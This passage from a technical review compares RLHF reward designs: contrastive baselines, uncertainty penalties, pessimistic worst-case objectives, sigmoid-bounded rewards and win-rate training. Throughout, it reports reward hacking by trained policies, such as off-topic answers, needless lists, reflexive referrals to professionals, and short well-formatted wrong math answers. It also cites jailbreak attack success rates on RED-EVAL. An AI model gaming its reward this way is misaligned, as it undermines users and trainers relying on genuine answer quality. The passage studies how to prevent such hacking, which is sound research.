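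Storing more answers seemed to improve helpfulness, as the gap between wins and losses grew from 2.9 points at k = 1 to 14.7 at k = 3 and 18.5 at k = 5. For harmlessness, the gap went from 15.7 to 11.7 to 17.7, which is consistent with no effect. The summarization figures are ambiguous. The printed gaps are positive and the text describes an improvement, but if the columns are in the same order as in the row for k = 5, the method lost to PPO by 3 points at k = 1 and by 15 at k = 3.

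Shen and colleagues also split prompts by the starting model's average score and found that low-scoring prompts gained more from training. They take this as a sign that contrastive rewards help with hard prompts, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that the method gives hard prompts less weight. Low-scoring prompts also have more room to improve, so ordinary PPO might show a similar pattern.

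A further test used Mistral-7B-Instruct, another open model. The contrastive policy and PPO scored almost the same on MT-Bench, which grades conversations out of 10 (6.90 and 6.88). The gap was much larger on RED-EVAL, which puts harmful questions in prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. On average, attacks succeeded 4.3% of the time against the contrastive policy, 11.6% against PPO and 16.1% against DPO. DPO did slightly better than the contrastive policy on two of the three prompt templates, so the contrastive policy's advantage over DPO came from the third.

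It is hard to tell how much of this comes from the baseline. Shen and colleagues don't state whether they also removed the division by the running standard deviation when they trained the PPO policy. If they didn't, some of the gain may come from that change, which they say improved performance. The factor λ is another difference, since it can greatly weaken the effective penalty for drifting from the starting model. A cleaner test would compare the two methods with the same scaling and a KL coefficient tuned separately for each.

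### Paying less for uncertain scores

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) points out that an ordinary reward model's score comes with no estimate of its reliability. Suppose two answers both score 2 points above the reference, but one resembles the reward model's training data and the other is unlike anything in it. The contrastive reward is 2 for both. To reward the unfamiliar answer less, the trainer needs another source of information.

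One way to discount unreliable scores is to train several reward models and see where they disagree. Suppose five of them score one answer 6, 6, 6, 6 and 1, and all five score another answer 4. The first answer has the higher mean, 5 to 4, but the lower minimum, 1 to 4. As a compromise between ranking by the mean and ranking by the minimum, a trainer can subtract a multiple of the variance from the mean.

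Hahami and colleagues show that all three rules come from one formula:

adjusted score = −β × log(average of exp(−r/β))

The average is over the plausible scores r for the answer, and β sets how cautious the trainer is. The formula approaches the mean as β grows and the minimum as β shrinks. If the plausible scores follow a bell curve, the formula equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. With β = 1, the disputed answer gets 2.58 and the undisputed one still gets 4.

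The bell-curve shortcut can be very inaccurate when β is small. At β = 0.25, it gives the disputed answer a score of −3, which is lower than any of the five scores, while the full formula gives 1.40. Variance estimates are also poor in small ensembles. Hahami and colleagues estimate a typical relative error of about 71% with five reward models.

*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) instead trained a single reward model to output a mean and a standard deviation for each answer. It measured uncertainty by how much an answer's score distribution overlaps with those of other answers, and subtracted a multiple of that uncertainty from the reward. With an ordinary reward model, the policy's win rate peaked around step 600 and then fell. With the penalty, the win rate rose for longer and peaked higher.

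Unlike a contrastive baseline, these penalties differ between answers to the same prompt, so they change the best policy even when the reward is otherwise linear.

Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization*, found that subtracting an uncertainty penalty from each answer's reward in DPO leaves only the difference between the two penalties in the loss. Two very uncertain answers can therefore get the same treatment as two certain ones. Their alternative multiplies each answer's reward term by a factor that depends on that answer's uncertainty, and it did better than standard DPO in a small test with GPT-2 Medium.

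The reliability of a comparison depends on the uncertainty in the difference between the response's score and the baseline's. If the reward model overrates every answer to a prompt by 3 points, the error cancels and the difference is exact. But if its errors on the two answers are independent, the difference is less certain than either score.

### Measuring the worst case from a baseline

A trainer can discount unreliable scores by considering every reward function that fits the preference data reasonably well. The trainer finds each policy's smallest reward margin over the reference under any of these functions, then picks the policy for which that margin is largest. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) analyses this method.

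The subtraction is essential here because preference data determine only the differences between scores. In the following example, many comparisons show that a modest answer beats the reference by about one point, but none include an unusual answer. Reward functions A and B both fit the data, and so does "B + 10", which adds 10 points to every score under B.

| Answer | A | B | B + 10 | Lowest score under A and B + 10 | Lowest lead |
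|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 2 | 2 | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| Modest | 3 | 3 | 13 | 3 | 1 |
| Unusual | 7 | −3 | 7 | 7 | −5 |

A trainer who compares answers by their lowest raw score picks the modest answer under A and B but the unusual one under A and B + 10, even though the unusual answer may be much worse than the reference. The choice depends on a constant that no preference data could determine. Each answer's lowest lead over the reference is the same in both cases and favours the modest answer.

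This is consistent with the earlier invariance proof, which assumes the trainer subtracts a fixed number from a single reward function's score. Here, the baseline's score changes with the reward function, so subtracting it changes which function gives the worst case.

The method also comes with a guarantee, and the argument is short. Let V(π; r) be the average score of policy π under reward function r, let R be the set of plausible reward functions, and define

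L(π) = minimum over r in R of [V(π; r) − V(reference; r)]

The reference has a lead of zero over itself under every r, so L(reference) = 0. The trainer picks the policy with the largest L and could have picked the reference, so the chosen policy has an L of at least 0. L is the policy's lowest lead under any r in R, so if R contains the true reward function, the policy's true lead is also at least 0 and it is no worse than the reference.

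The guarantee holds on average over prompts, so the policy may do worse than the reference on some of them. A policy that copies the reference also satisfies the guarantee. Zhan and colleagues further prove that their method comes close to any other policy whose answers the data cover well, and that the bound on the shortfall halves with four times as many comparisons. They suggest using the answers in the preference data as the reference, which ensures that the policy is at least as good as its data.

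Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, had already proved a similar result for an approach they call relative pessimism, in tasks where the data include the rewards, such as simulated robot control. Absolute pessimism, which uses a policy's own worst-case score, guarantees improvement over the policy that collected the data only if the trainer sets the degree of caution well. Relative pessimism guarantees a result no worse than that policy whatever the degree of caution. In one of their tasks, it beat the data-collecting policy across settings from 0.01 to 10.

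In the most cautious setting, the method ignores the observed rewards and resembles imitation of the data, because if any reward function is plausible, every departure from the reference might be a mistake.

### Practical versions

Zhan and colleagues note that finding the policy with the best worst-case performance is computationally hard in general. Later work looked for versions of this approach that were practical for training language models.

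Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, replaced the strict set of plausible functions with a cost for fitting the preference data badly, and added a KL penalty. Under some mathematical conditions, one can then find the best policy for each reward function first and search over reward functions afterwards. Rearranging the formula for the best policy gives

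r(x, y0) = β × log(π(y0|x)/π0(y0|x)) + β × log Z(x)

for a baseline answer y0, where π0 is the starting model. The policy's own best value, after the KL penalty, is β × log Z(x). Subtracting the baseline's score cancels that term and leaves −β × log(π(y0|x)/π0(y0|x)), which is smallest when the policy gives the baseline answer a high probability. The whole procedure therefore reduces to DPO plus a term that trains the policy to imitate the baseline answers.

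They give a small example of why adding an imitation term to the DPO loss helps. There are three possible answers, a, b and c, worth 1, 0.5 and 0, and the only comparison in the data prefers a to b. Any policy that never writes b minimises the DPO loss, including one that writes c half the time. Adding a term for imitating a moves all the probability to a.

In tests on two models with about 7 billion parameters, Liu and colleagues used the preferred answers in the data as the baseline. GPT-4 preferred the resulting policy's answers to DPO's 56% of the time for one model and 54% for the other, on 150 prompts each. Neither result is clearly different from an even split. The new policies also scored slightly higher on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0. The gains are small but consistent, and the imitation term adds little computation.

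Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, kept an explicit reward model. Three of the five researchers, including Wei Shen, also worked on contrastive rewards. Their method treats a score as a weighted sum of the features in the reward model's last layer, and considers all weights close enough to the fitted ones. The lowest lead then has a simple form:

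lowest lead = fitted lead − b × √(gᵀM⁻¹g)

Here g is the difference between the average features of the policy's answers and those of the reference responses. M measures how much preference data the reward model was trained on in each direction of feature space, and b sets the degree of caution. Suppose b = 1 and the policy's features move 3 units from the reference's. If M is 100 in that direction, the penalty is 0.3, and if M is 1, the penalty is 3. The policy can therefore move far from the reference with only a small penalty, as long as the data cover that direction.

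The KL penalty does not make this distinction. Zhang and colleagues kept it anyway and reported better results than PPO on dialogue and summaries in human-assisted evaluations. Their theory assumes an infinitely wide network, so the penalty is an approximation in practice. The 2025 paper *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* derives a related penalty that measures distance from the average features of the starting model's answers.

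Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, made the reward model itself cautious. They sampled several answers per prompt and picked the one the reward model scored highest. They adjusted the reward model to reduce that answer's lead over answers from a reference policy, while still requiring the model to predict the preference data. Scores should fall most for answers whose high scores the data did not support.

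On a summarisation task, the samples that the adjusted reward model scored highest beat human-written summaries 39.2% of the time, compared with 32.0% for the original model. PPO also produced a good policy on the adjusted rewards without a KL penalty, even though that policy moved far from the data. This is some evidence that the KL penalty partly makes up for reward models that are too confident about unfamiliar answers.

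### When the true reward is not in the set

All these guarantees require the true reward function to be among those the trainer considers, and an ensemble may not cover enough of the possibilities. Sun and colleagues tested five separately trained reward models on ordinary chat and on mathematics, legal questions, Chinese and Japanese. The models disagreed about as much on ordinary chat as on the unfamiliar material, so their disagreement was a poor indicator of where they might be wrong.

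A wider set would help with that, but not with errors in the preferences. In these proofs, the "true" reward function is the one that generated the labellers' choices. If labellers tend to prefer a confident wrong date to an admission of doubt, the true reward function will score the wrong date higher. More data of the same kind would make the trainer more certain that the confident answer has a positive lead. The resulting policy could satisfy the guarantee and still be less accurate than the reference.

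## The view that rewards should level off once the reference is beaten

A trainer who distrusts very large leads can keep one reward model and give little extra reward for any lead beyond the first few points, which is simpler than searching over many reward functions. On this view, training should push the policy to beat the reference, but a huge margin probably reflects an error in the reward model and should receive hardly more reward than a clear win.

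The two main rewards of this kind are log-sigmoid(d), from Wang and colleagues, and sigmoid(d), from Fu and colleagues. Each did better than raw scores in its designers' tests. It is less clear whether the improvement came from the comparison with a reference, because simply limiting the size of the reward also helps.

### Why very high scores are suspect

Fu and colleagues used reward scores to calculate the reward model's predicted chance that the policy's answer beats the starting model's, then compared it with how often DeepSeek-V3 preferred the policy's answer. The two moved together at first, but the link weakened once the predicted chance passed about 80%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward score lead of only 1.4 points gives an 80% chance.

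Their examples from policies trained on raw scores show what can happen when training keeps raising the score past the reference. Asked for slides on chip design in aerospace, one policy wrote about "cosmic threads" and "celestial gardens". Another, asked to compare the price of a Caribbean trip with one to Las Vegas, praised Caribbean beaches at length and never compared the prices.

Training favors such answers because the best policy multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r/β). *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the case where the starting model's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. By its formula, with β = 0.1, 63% of the trained policy's answers score in the starting model's top tenth, and less than 1% score in the bottom half. A reward model that ranked the bottom half at random would therefore hardly change the result.

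However, training can amplify mistakes in the reward model's highest scores. If the reward model gives those scores to the worst 1% of answers, the trained policy writes those answers 9.5% of the time with β = 0.1 and 63% of the time with β = 0.01.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that the reward model should become more accurate at scoring the best answers. They had GPT-4.1 compare pairs of excellent answers and write grading criteria that distinguish them. On health prompts, a policy trained with criteria written from the prompt alone beat a stronger model, Qwen3-8B, 21.7% of the time, while one trained with criteria refined on four varied pairs of excellent answers beat it 34.4% of the time. GPT-4.1 also judged these comparisons, but scores on HealthBench, which uses criteria from experts, rose too, from 0.300 to 0.351.

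A reward that levels off is much cheaper, but it removes most of the distinction between a good answer and an excellent one. This trade is sensible only if the judge can't make that distinction reliably.

### Deriving the log-sigmoid reward

Wang and colleagues start from a goal and work back to a reward. They want the policy to write what the starting model would write, but restricted to good answers. By Bayes' rule, such a policy gives answer y a probability proportional to

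π0(y|x) × P(good | x, y)

where π0 is the starting model. Raising the second factor to the power 1/β lets the trainer decide how strongly to favour good answers.

The best policy under a KL penalty is proportional to π0(y|x) × exp(reward/β). The two expressions agree if the reward is log P(good | x, y).

It remains to say what "good" means. Wang and colleagues call an answer good if the judge would prefer it to a reference response. The Bradley–Terry formula puts the chance of that at sigmoid(r − r_ref), so the reward is

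log-sigmoid(r − r_ref)

An answer with a 99% chance of beating the reference has a lead of 4.6 points, and one with a 99.9% chance has a lead of 6.9. With β = 1, training on raw scores multiplies the probability of the second answer relative to the first by exp(2.3), or about 10. Training on log-sigmoid rewards multiplies it by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. With β = 0.1, the factors are about ten billion and 1.09.

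People would see little difference between two answers that both almost always beat a decent reference, and a reward model probably can't rank them accurately. The factor of 10 therefore pushes training strongly in a direction that may be mostly noise.

The derivation works for any reference, but the choice matters in practice because the reward is nearly linear below the reference and nearly flat well above it. Wang and colleagues wanted a reference that the policy could reach and at which the reward model was still informative, so they chose the 85th percentile for helpfulness. To estimate it, they trained one predictor for the mean score on a prompt and another for the standard deviation, then calculated the percentile assuming a normal distribution.

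For harmlessness, the canned refusal does the same job: once an answer clearly beats it, the policy gains little by adding further warnings.

### Testing the log-sigmoid reward

Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with PPO and compared the resulting policies using two judges that had no part in the training: a larger PaLM 2 model, and a reward model with far more parameters than the one that supplied the rewards. Both judges preferred the policies trained on log-sigmoid rewards to those trained on raw scores at every KL distance from the starting model. The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the smaller one, so it may share some of its errors.

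Comparing policies at equal distances from the starting model is important because log-sigmoid is flatter than the raw score. With the same β, it would leave the policy closer to the starting model and could look safer for that reason alone. Wang and colleagues used smaller values of β for log-sigmoid to compensate.

Policies trained on raw helpfulness scores increasingly wrote lists, and those trained on raw harmlessness scores increasingly told people to consult a doctor, lawyer or other professional. Both habits earn high scores without making answers better. The log-sigmoid transformation substantially reduced both. It also left fewer answers with very low scores, as one would expect from a reward that rises mostly when weak answers improve.

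Neither half of the method worked alone. Subtracting the reference score without the log-sigmoid made no difference, as expected from the invariance proof. Applying the log-sigmoid to raw scores did worse than using the raw scores unchanged.

The second result follows because the level of scores on each prompt is arbitrary. In the earlier example, the poems scored 7 and 5 and the tax answers scored 1 and −1. Both pairs differ by 2 points, but taking the log-sigmoid of the raw scores gives the better poem an advantage of 0.006 and the better tax answer an advantage of 1.0. Subtracting a reference score first removes this distortion.

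### Requiring a win on every property

Developers usually want answers to have several properties at once, such as being helpful and harmless. They commonly train a reward model for each property and take a weighted sum of the scores, so a very high score on one property can make up for a poor score on another.

Wang and colleagues compare an answer that has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each of two properties with one that has a 45% chance on the first property and a 99% chance on the second. The first answer leads the reference by 2.2 points on each property, while the second trails it by 0.2 points on one and leads by 4.6 on the other. Both answers have a total lead of 4.4 points, so training on raw scores favours neither.

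Adding log-sigmoid rewards gives a different result because a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product. The first answer's chance of winning on both properties is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the second's is 0.45 × 0.99 = 0.45. With β = 1, training raises the probability of the balanced first answer relative to the second by a factor of 1.8.

Multiplying the chances assumes that, for a given prompt and answer, the judgement on one property is independent of the judgement on the other. If two reward models measure almost the same thing, this assumption fails, and the shared property in effect counts twice. An answer with a 90% chance of winning on each property then has about a 90% chance of winning on both, but multiplying gives 81%.

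Wang and colleagues tested rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness, counting an answer as a win only if it beat the starting model's median score on both. Summed log-sigmoid rewards produced more wins than the best weighted sum of raw scores. The result was the same when the researchers left the starting model unchanged, sampled up to 191 answers per prompt and kept the one with the highest combined reward. Little reward hacking is possible with this sampling method, so they attribute the gain to requiring a win on both properties.

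The reference scores replace the weights in this scheme. If the trainer lowers the reference score for one property, the reward for that property levels off sooner and training concentrates on the other.

Weighted sums can also fail when every reward is accurate. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with equal rewards for a correct answer, the right format and an acceptable length. Between steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090, as the model learned to write short, well-formatted wrong answers.

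A correct answer in the right format and length would still have earned the highest total reward. But once nearly every sampled answer was wrong, training had few correct ones to reinforce.

Yuan and colleagues use adaptive weights, which rise for whichever reward is lagging, unstable or no longer improving. For Qwen3-4B, average accuracy on three sets of problems was 55.9% before training, 37.5% after training with fixed weights and 60.7% with adaptive weights. Format scores were lower with adaptive weights, at 70% against 94%.

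A stricter alternative is to multiply the rewards, as *SAIL-RL* (2025) does when training models that handle both images and text. A wrong answer in perfect format then gets no reward, whereas an average of three rewards would give it two thirds. The drawback is that every answer gets zero until one succeeds on every property. Summing log-sigmoid rewards falls between multiplying and averaging. Failure on any property lowers the total sharply, but an answer that fails less badly still gets a higher reward.

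### Preference as Reward

Fu and colleagues call their sigmoid reward Preference as Reward because it equals the reward model's estimated chance that a response beats the reference. They use ten reference responses per prompt by default.

On this view, a reward should be bounded, and it should rise quickly at first and then level off. Log-sigmoid only partly fits, because it has a ceiling of zero but no floor. The sigmoid stays between 0 and 1 and is steepest when the lead over the reference is zero, which is roughly where a policy begins if it starts as a copy of the model that wrote the references.

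They compared this reward with several alternatives by training Gemma2-2B with PPO for one pass through the data. DeepSeek-V3 judged the responses for the results below. The win rates are against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, statistically corrected for answer length, and MT-Bench is scored out of 10.

| Training reward | Length-controlled win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0% | 4.56 |
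| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Weight-averaged reward models | 60.7% | 4.73 |
| Min-max scaling | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| Sigmoid | 70.8% | 5.06 |

For the fourth row, Fu and colleagues trained five reward models and averaged their parameters into one model. Min-max scaling subtracts the lowest score seen so far and divides by the difference between the highest and lowest scores. Four other methods ended with win rates of 0.03% or less.

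The win rate is not a fully independent test of the sigmoid reward. It compares the policy's responses with those of the starting model, which also wrote the reference responses in training, so the reward trains the policy for almost the same comparison that the win rate measures. MT-Bench is more independent because it grades answers without comparing them with the starting model's, although DeepSeek-V3 is the judge in both. The sigmoid reward still comes first on MT-Bench, but it beats the starting model by only half a point. The order of the others also changes, with log-sigmoid moving ahead of the averaged reward models.

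Log-sigmoid's win rate of 47.6% seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' results. One possible reason is that Fu and colleagues used a KL penalty coefficient of 0.005 for every method, while the lowest Wang and colleagues used for log-sigmoid on helpfulness was about 0.02. The models and reward scales also differ, so this comparison doesn't show which curve is better.

Similarly, the 0.1% for raw scores doesn't measure how well PPO could perform with careful tuning. The win rate improved when Fu and colleagues raised the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 in another test with raw scores.

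### Other models, other algorithms and human judges

Fu and colleagues then trained four base models on a dataset of helpful dialogues, with GPT-5-nano as judge. Under PPO with raw scores, Gemma2-2B's win rate slowly declined while its reward kept rising, and Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B collapsed completely. With the sigmoid reward, all three stayed stable. Qwen3-4B didn't collapse under either reward, and the sigmoid brought no clear benefit. Fu and colleagues suspect its earlier training in reasoning made it less sensitive to the shape of the reward.

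Results with A2C, a simpler relative of PPO that also has a critic, varied by model. Gemma2-2B ended with a win rate of 40% when trained on raw scores and about 74% with the sigmoid, while Llama3.1-8B trained stably with either reward.

The effect was weaker under GRPO. On Llama3.1-8B, the win rate with raw scores fell from about 68% to 52%, while with the sigmoid it fell only to about 62%. On Qwen3-4B, raw scores did slightly better than the sigmoid, at 84% against 81%. DPO reached about 74% on Llama3.1-8B, beating both versions of GRPO.

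Two annotators labelled 200 comparisons by hand, all from the Gemma2-2B run with PPO and the sigmoid reward. Counting a tie as half a win, they chose the policy's answer over the starting model's 70.0% and 71.5% of the time, and GPT-5-nano chose it 68.5% of the time. This supports the automatic judge's overall win rate for that run. It provides little evidence about the ranking of methods, because the annotators saw no answers from policies trained with the alternatives.

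Fu and colleagues also report that the sigmoid has only a limited effect on peak quality, the win rate of the best version saved during training. A trainer who used raw scores and stopped at the right moment would lose much less than the table suggests. The sigmoid's main practical benefit is a longer period in which the trainer can safely stop. The reward curve also flattens during that period, so the trainer can tell when to stop without running outside evaluations.

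### Is it the limit or the comparison?

Min-max scaling uses no reference responses, yet its win rate is only 3.8 points below the sigmoid's. AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 prompts, so sampling error could account for a gap of about 4.5 points if the two results were independent. Much of the sigmoid's benefit may therefore come from bounding the reward.

Other tests support the same conclusion. Fu and colleagues found that capping raw scores at a fixed maximum reduced reward hacking, again without any references. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, found the same when they used a reward model to steer a fixed model's choice of words without any training. When they steered strongly with uncapped rewards, GPT-4 rated the steered answers at least as good as the unsteered ones less than 40% of the time. Capping the reward raised that share.

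The limit has to stay fixed, however. One method that failed in Fu and colleagues' comparison clipped each score to within one standard deviation of the running average, so the highest reward the policy could earn rose as its scores rose.

Besides bounding the reward, min-max scaling strengthens the KL penalty, which may also be why it works. At any given moment, it only shifts the scores and divides them by their range, and the division makes the penalty larger relative to the reward. With an invented range of 20 points, a coefficient of 0.005 has the same effect as 0.1 would on unscaled scores. Dividing by an invented standard deviation of 3 would raise it only to 0.015, which might be why standardising the scores failed. The range grows as training finds more extreme scores, so the effective penalty grows too.

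Some evidence suggests that the comparison with a reference also matters. Applying the sigmoid to raw scores did substantially worse than applying it to the difference between a response's score and a reference's score. One reference per prompt worked about as well as ten. When Fu and colleagues trained for a second pass through the data, the win rates for min-max scaling and averaged reward models fell, while the sigmoid's stayed high.

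An uncentred sigmoid is steepest at a score of zero, which may be far from the scores the policy's answers get. If most answers score 6, the reward is almost flat from the first training step. Perhaps the references help only by moving the steep part closer to those scores, and subtracting a single number from the scores on all prompts would do the same.

Wang, Lin and colleagues give a theoretical reason for the S shape that doesn't depend on high scores being unreliable. They assume that the reward for an answer must lie between 0 and B, that a KL penalty limits how far the policy moves, and that the trainer knows the user's true preferences. The best reward is then a step function, with 0 for answers below some threshold for the prompt and B for answers above it. A smaller gap between the rewards for good and bad answers would leave some of the available incentive unused.

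The best threshold equals the average quality that the resulting policy achieves. If the starting model's answers are spread evenly in quality between 0 and 1, the threshold is 0.62 when B/β = 1 and 0.88 when B/β = 4. The threshold is therefore a reference value for each prompt that lies above the starting model's average. In practice, a sigmoid replaces the step, because a step is too sensitive to small changes in score near the threshold.

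They also ran the closest existing test of a plain cap against a comparison, with Qwen3-8B on Reddit questions. The numbers are average scores from the reward model that did the steering:

| Reward | First steering method | Second steering method |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 3.26 | 3.10 |
| Capped score | 3.29 | 2.96 |
| Sigmoid centred on the starting model's mean | 3.30 | 3.18 |
| Sigmoid centred on the derived threshold | 3.40 | 3.37 |

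The sigmoid centred on the mean was no better than a cap with the first method, which scores candidate words directly, but clearly better with the second, which learns to predict the score of the finished answer. The derived threshold did best with both. But a higher average from the same reward model could be a sign of reward hacking, and GPT-4 didn't compare the capped answers with the centred ones. The test also didn't involve any training.

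A bound also provides less protection than it seems to. Wang, Lin and colleagues prove that it limits how far the best policy can move from the starting model, and that this limit is proportional to B/β. With Fu and colleagues' settings, a maximum reward of 1 and β = 0.005, the limit is a KL divergence of 200. In Wang and colleagues' harmlessness runs, a policy trained on raw scores was already recommending professional help in response to many different questions at a divergence of about 14.

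The best policy under the sigmoid reward would therefore still favor answers with very high scores. Going from a 99% to a 99.9% chance of winning would multiply an answer's relative probability by about 6 at β = 0.005. The sigmoid mainly slows the policy's progress toward those scores, because the gradient is small once most answers are well ahead of the reference. This fits Fu and colleagues' description of the second-pass results as showing that the method delays reward hacking.

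Quantile rewards are also bounded, and they make the difference between a limit and a levelling-off easier to see. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) rewards an answer with the share of the starting model's answers that it matches or beats. An answer that beats them all earns 1, regardless of the margin. On programming problems, the resulting policy passed 32.7% of tests, compared with 30.2% for DPO and 20.9% for the starting model.

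But the starting model's quantile rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in Zhang, Wang and colleagues' calculation. With β = 0.1, the best policy still draws 63% of its answers from the top tenth of that range, so a bound alone doesn't keep a policy away from the scores most likely to be wrong.

Levelling off can also stop useful learning. *SHIFT* (2026), which fine-tunes video generators, applied a sigmoid to the scores of a model that tells real videos from generated ones. The rewards bunched up near 0 or 1, the differences within each group of samples almost vanished, and training stalled. Raw scores worked better, with a cap on how far each sample could differ from its group. The sigmoid was not centred on a reference, so the failure is another reason to check where the steep part of the curve lies.

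To separate the limit from the comparison, a trainer could run four rewards side by side:

| | No limit | Levels off |
|---|---|---|
| Same offset for every prompt | r − c | sigmoid(r − c) |
| Reference score for each prompt | r − r_ref | sigmoid(r − r_ref) |

Here c is the starting model's average score over all prompts. Existing tests of an uncentred sigmoid set c to zero, so they omit the most informative case. A fifth run could use sigmoid(r − r_ref) with the reference scores shuffled among prompts. This would keep the spread of offsets but remove the comparison between each response and the reference for its own prompt.

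Each reward would need several random seeds and its own range of KL coefficients, so that one could compare policies at equal distances from the starting model. The judges should include people, and the opposing answers should come from a model that didn't write the references. If sigmoid(r − c) did as well as sigmoid(r − r_ref), the benefit would come from the limit, and trainers could skip generating references. If it did worse, and shuffling the references also hurt results, then comparing answers to the same prompt would provide a benefit that a limit can't.

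## The view that beating a reference is the proper goal of training

In the arguments so far, comparison with a reference is a means to steadier updates, caution about doubtful scores, or a limit on the reward for a high score. *Preference learning made easy* treats it as the goal of training. Zhang and Ranganath argue that training should aim directly at a win rate against some opponent, because that is all preference data alone can support.

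Their theorem is correct, but it doesn't settle which opponent to beat or who should judge. Those choices largely determine whether a higher win rate means better answers.

### Two conditions and a short proof

Zhang and Ranganath set two conditions for a score that summarises a policy's performance against an opponent (the model or dataset that supplies the reference responses) using only preference data.

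Preference consistency covers the simplest case, in which the policy and its opponent each give one fixed answer to a single prompt. It requires the policy's score to be higher when the judge is more likely to prefer the policy's answer. Without this condition, a model could get a high score for always writing the answer that the judge likes less.

Prevalence consistency requires the mark for a mixture to be the average of its components' marks, weighted by how often each component occurs. If a policy behaves like model 1 on 70% of occasions and like model 2 on 30%, its mark must be 0.7 times model 1's mark plus 0.3 times model 2's. The same applies to mixtures of prompts and opponents.

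The proof follows almost at once. Any policy is a mixture of policies that each write a single answer, and one can split up the prompts and the opponent in the same way. Prevalence consistency turns the mark into a weighted sum of the simplest cases. Preference consistency makes each of those an increasing function h of the judge's preference probability. The mark is therefore

average of h(P(y beats y'))

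over prompts, the policy's answers y and the opponent's answers y'. If h leaves the probability unchanged, this is the ordinary win rate. Other measures break one of the conditions. For example, a policy can rank stored pairs of answers accurately and almost never write any of them, so ranking accuracy violates prevalence consistency.

The argument depends heavily on the averaging condition, which a developer could reasonably reject. The condition rules out marks based on a policy's worst prompts or on the best of several attempts. Suppose one policy always solves a certain problem and another never does. An even mixture of the two solves it within two attempts 75% of the time, but the average of their separate marks is 50%.

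In *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) train models to succeed at least once in k attempts. They point out that ordinary training gives equal weight to raising success from 90% to 100% and raising it from 0% to 10%. The first is usually easier, so training tends to concentrate on problems the model can already solve. Their objective is equivalent to multiplying the reward for a correct answer by k(1 − p)^(k−1), where p is the best policy's success rate on that problem. With k = 4, the multiplier is 2.9 when p is 10% and 0.004 when p is 90%. They also derive the best policy when the goal is the highest-ranked of k answers, which requires only comparisons between answers. Developers can therefore use preference data to train for goals other than an average win rate.

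### Which methods train for it

If the Bradley–Terry formula holds, RLHF maximises a form of win rate, subject to a KL penalty. DPO has the same optimal policy, but its loss can improve during training while the win rate gets worse.

Zhang and Ranganath illustrate this with three possible answers, A, B and C. The judge prefers A to B 90% of the time, B to C 60% of the time, and A to C 93% of the time. The table compares two policies with the starting model at β = 1. Each comparison uses fresh pairs, with one answer from the policy and one from the starting model.

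| | Writes A | Writes B | Writes C | DPO loss | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10% | 50% | 40% | 0.693 | 50% |
| Policy 1 | 10% | 60% | 30% | 0.686 | 51% |
| Policy 2 | 80% | 0.1% | 19.9% | 0.860 | 78% |

(The losses and win rates here follow from the stated probabilities. Zhang and Ranganath print different figures for the two policies, but in the same order.)

Policy 2 is far better by win rate, but its DPO loss is worse than the starting model's. DPO treats changes in a policy's probabilities as predictions of what the judge will prefer. Policy 2 has cut B's probability so sharply that it implicitly predicts C will nearly always beat B. The loss penalises that mistake heavily, even though the policy almost never writes B.

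Training on stored pairs also lets a policy reach the lowest DPO loss while often writing an answer that is in none of those pairs, as in Liu and colleagues' example. Zhang and Ranganath therefore recommend choosing among saved versions of a DPO model by win rate rather than loss.

Fine-tuning on preferred answers has a lower ceiling. Suppose a developer samples pairs from the starting model, keeps the winners and trains the model to imitate them. A perfect imitator would multiply each answer's original probability by its average chance of beating another answer from the starting model, then rescale. Its win rate against the starting model would be

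0.5 + 2 × variance of that chance

with the variance averaged over prompts. If the judge is perfectly consistent and there are no ties, the chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Their variance is then 1/12, which gives a win rate of 66.7%. More training on the same kind of data can't raise it. If the judge reverses a quarter of its choices at random, the ceiling falls to 54%. A developer can raise the ceiling by filtering more strictly, for example by keeping only the best of eight answers.

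### When the optimiser matters more than the objective

Zhang and Ranganath tested these methods on Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, using the public OpenAssistant dataset and Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues. For each dataset, they trained a judge model, relabelled all the preferences with it, and used the same judge to measure win rates. Because the judge's preferences are correct by definition in this setup, a flawed evaluation can't explain a poor result.

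They ran PPO in 36 settings per dataset, combining three choices of h (the probability, its logarithm or its log-odds), four KL coefficients from 0.001 to 1, and three sources of preference probabilities (the judge, a learned copy of it, or a Bradley–Terry reward model).

Win rates against the starting model ranged from 34% to 70% on the Anthropic data and from 44% to 67% on OpenAssistant. In 19 of the 72 settings, the policy ended up below 50%, which is worse than no training. Access to the true judge didn't reliably help. With log-odds and a KL coefficient of 0.001 on the Anthropic data, PPO's win rate was 42% using the true judge and 70% using the reward model.

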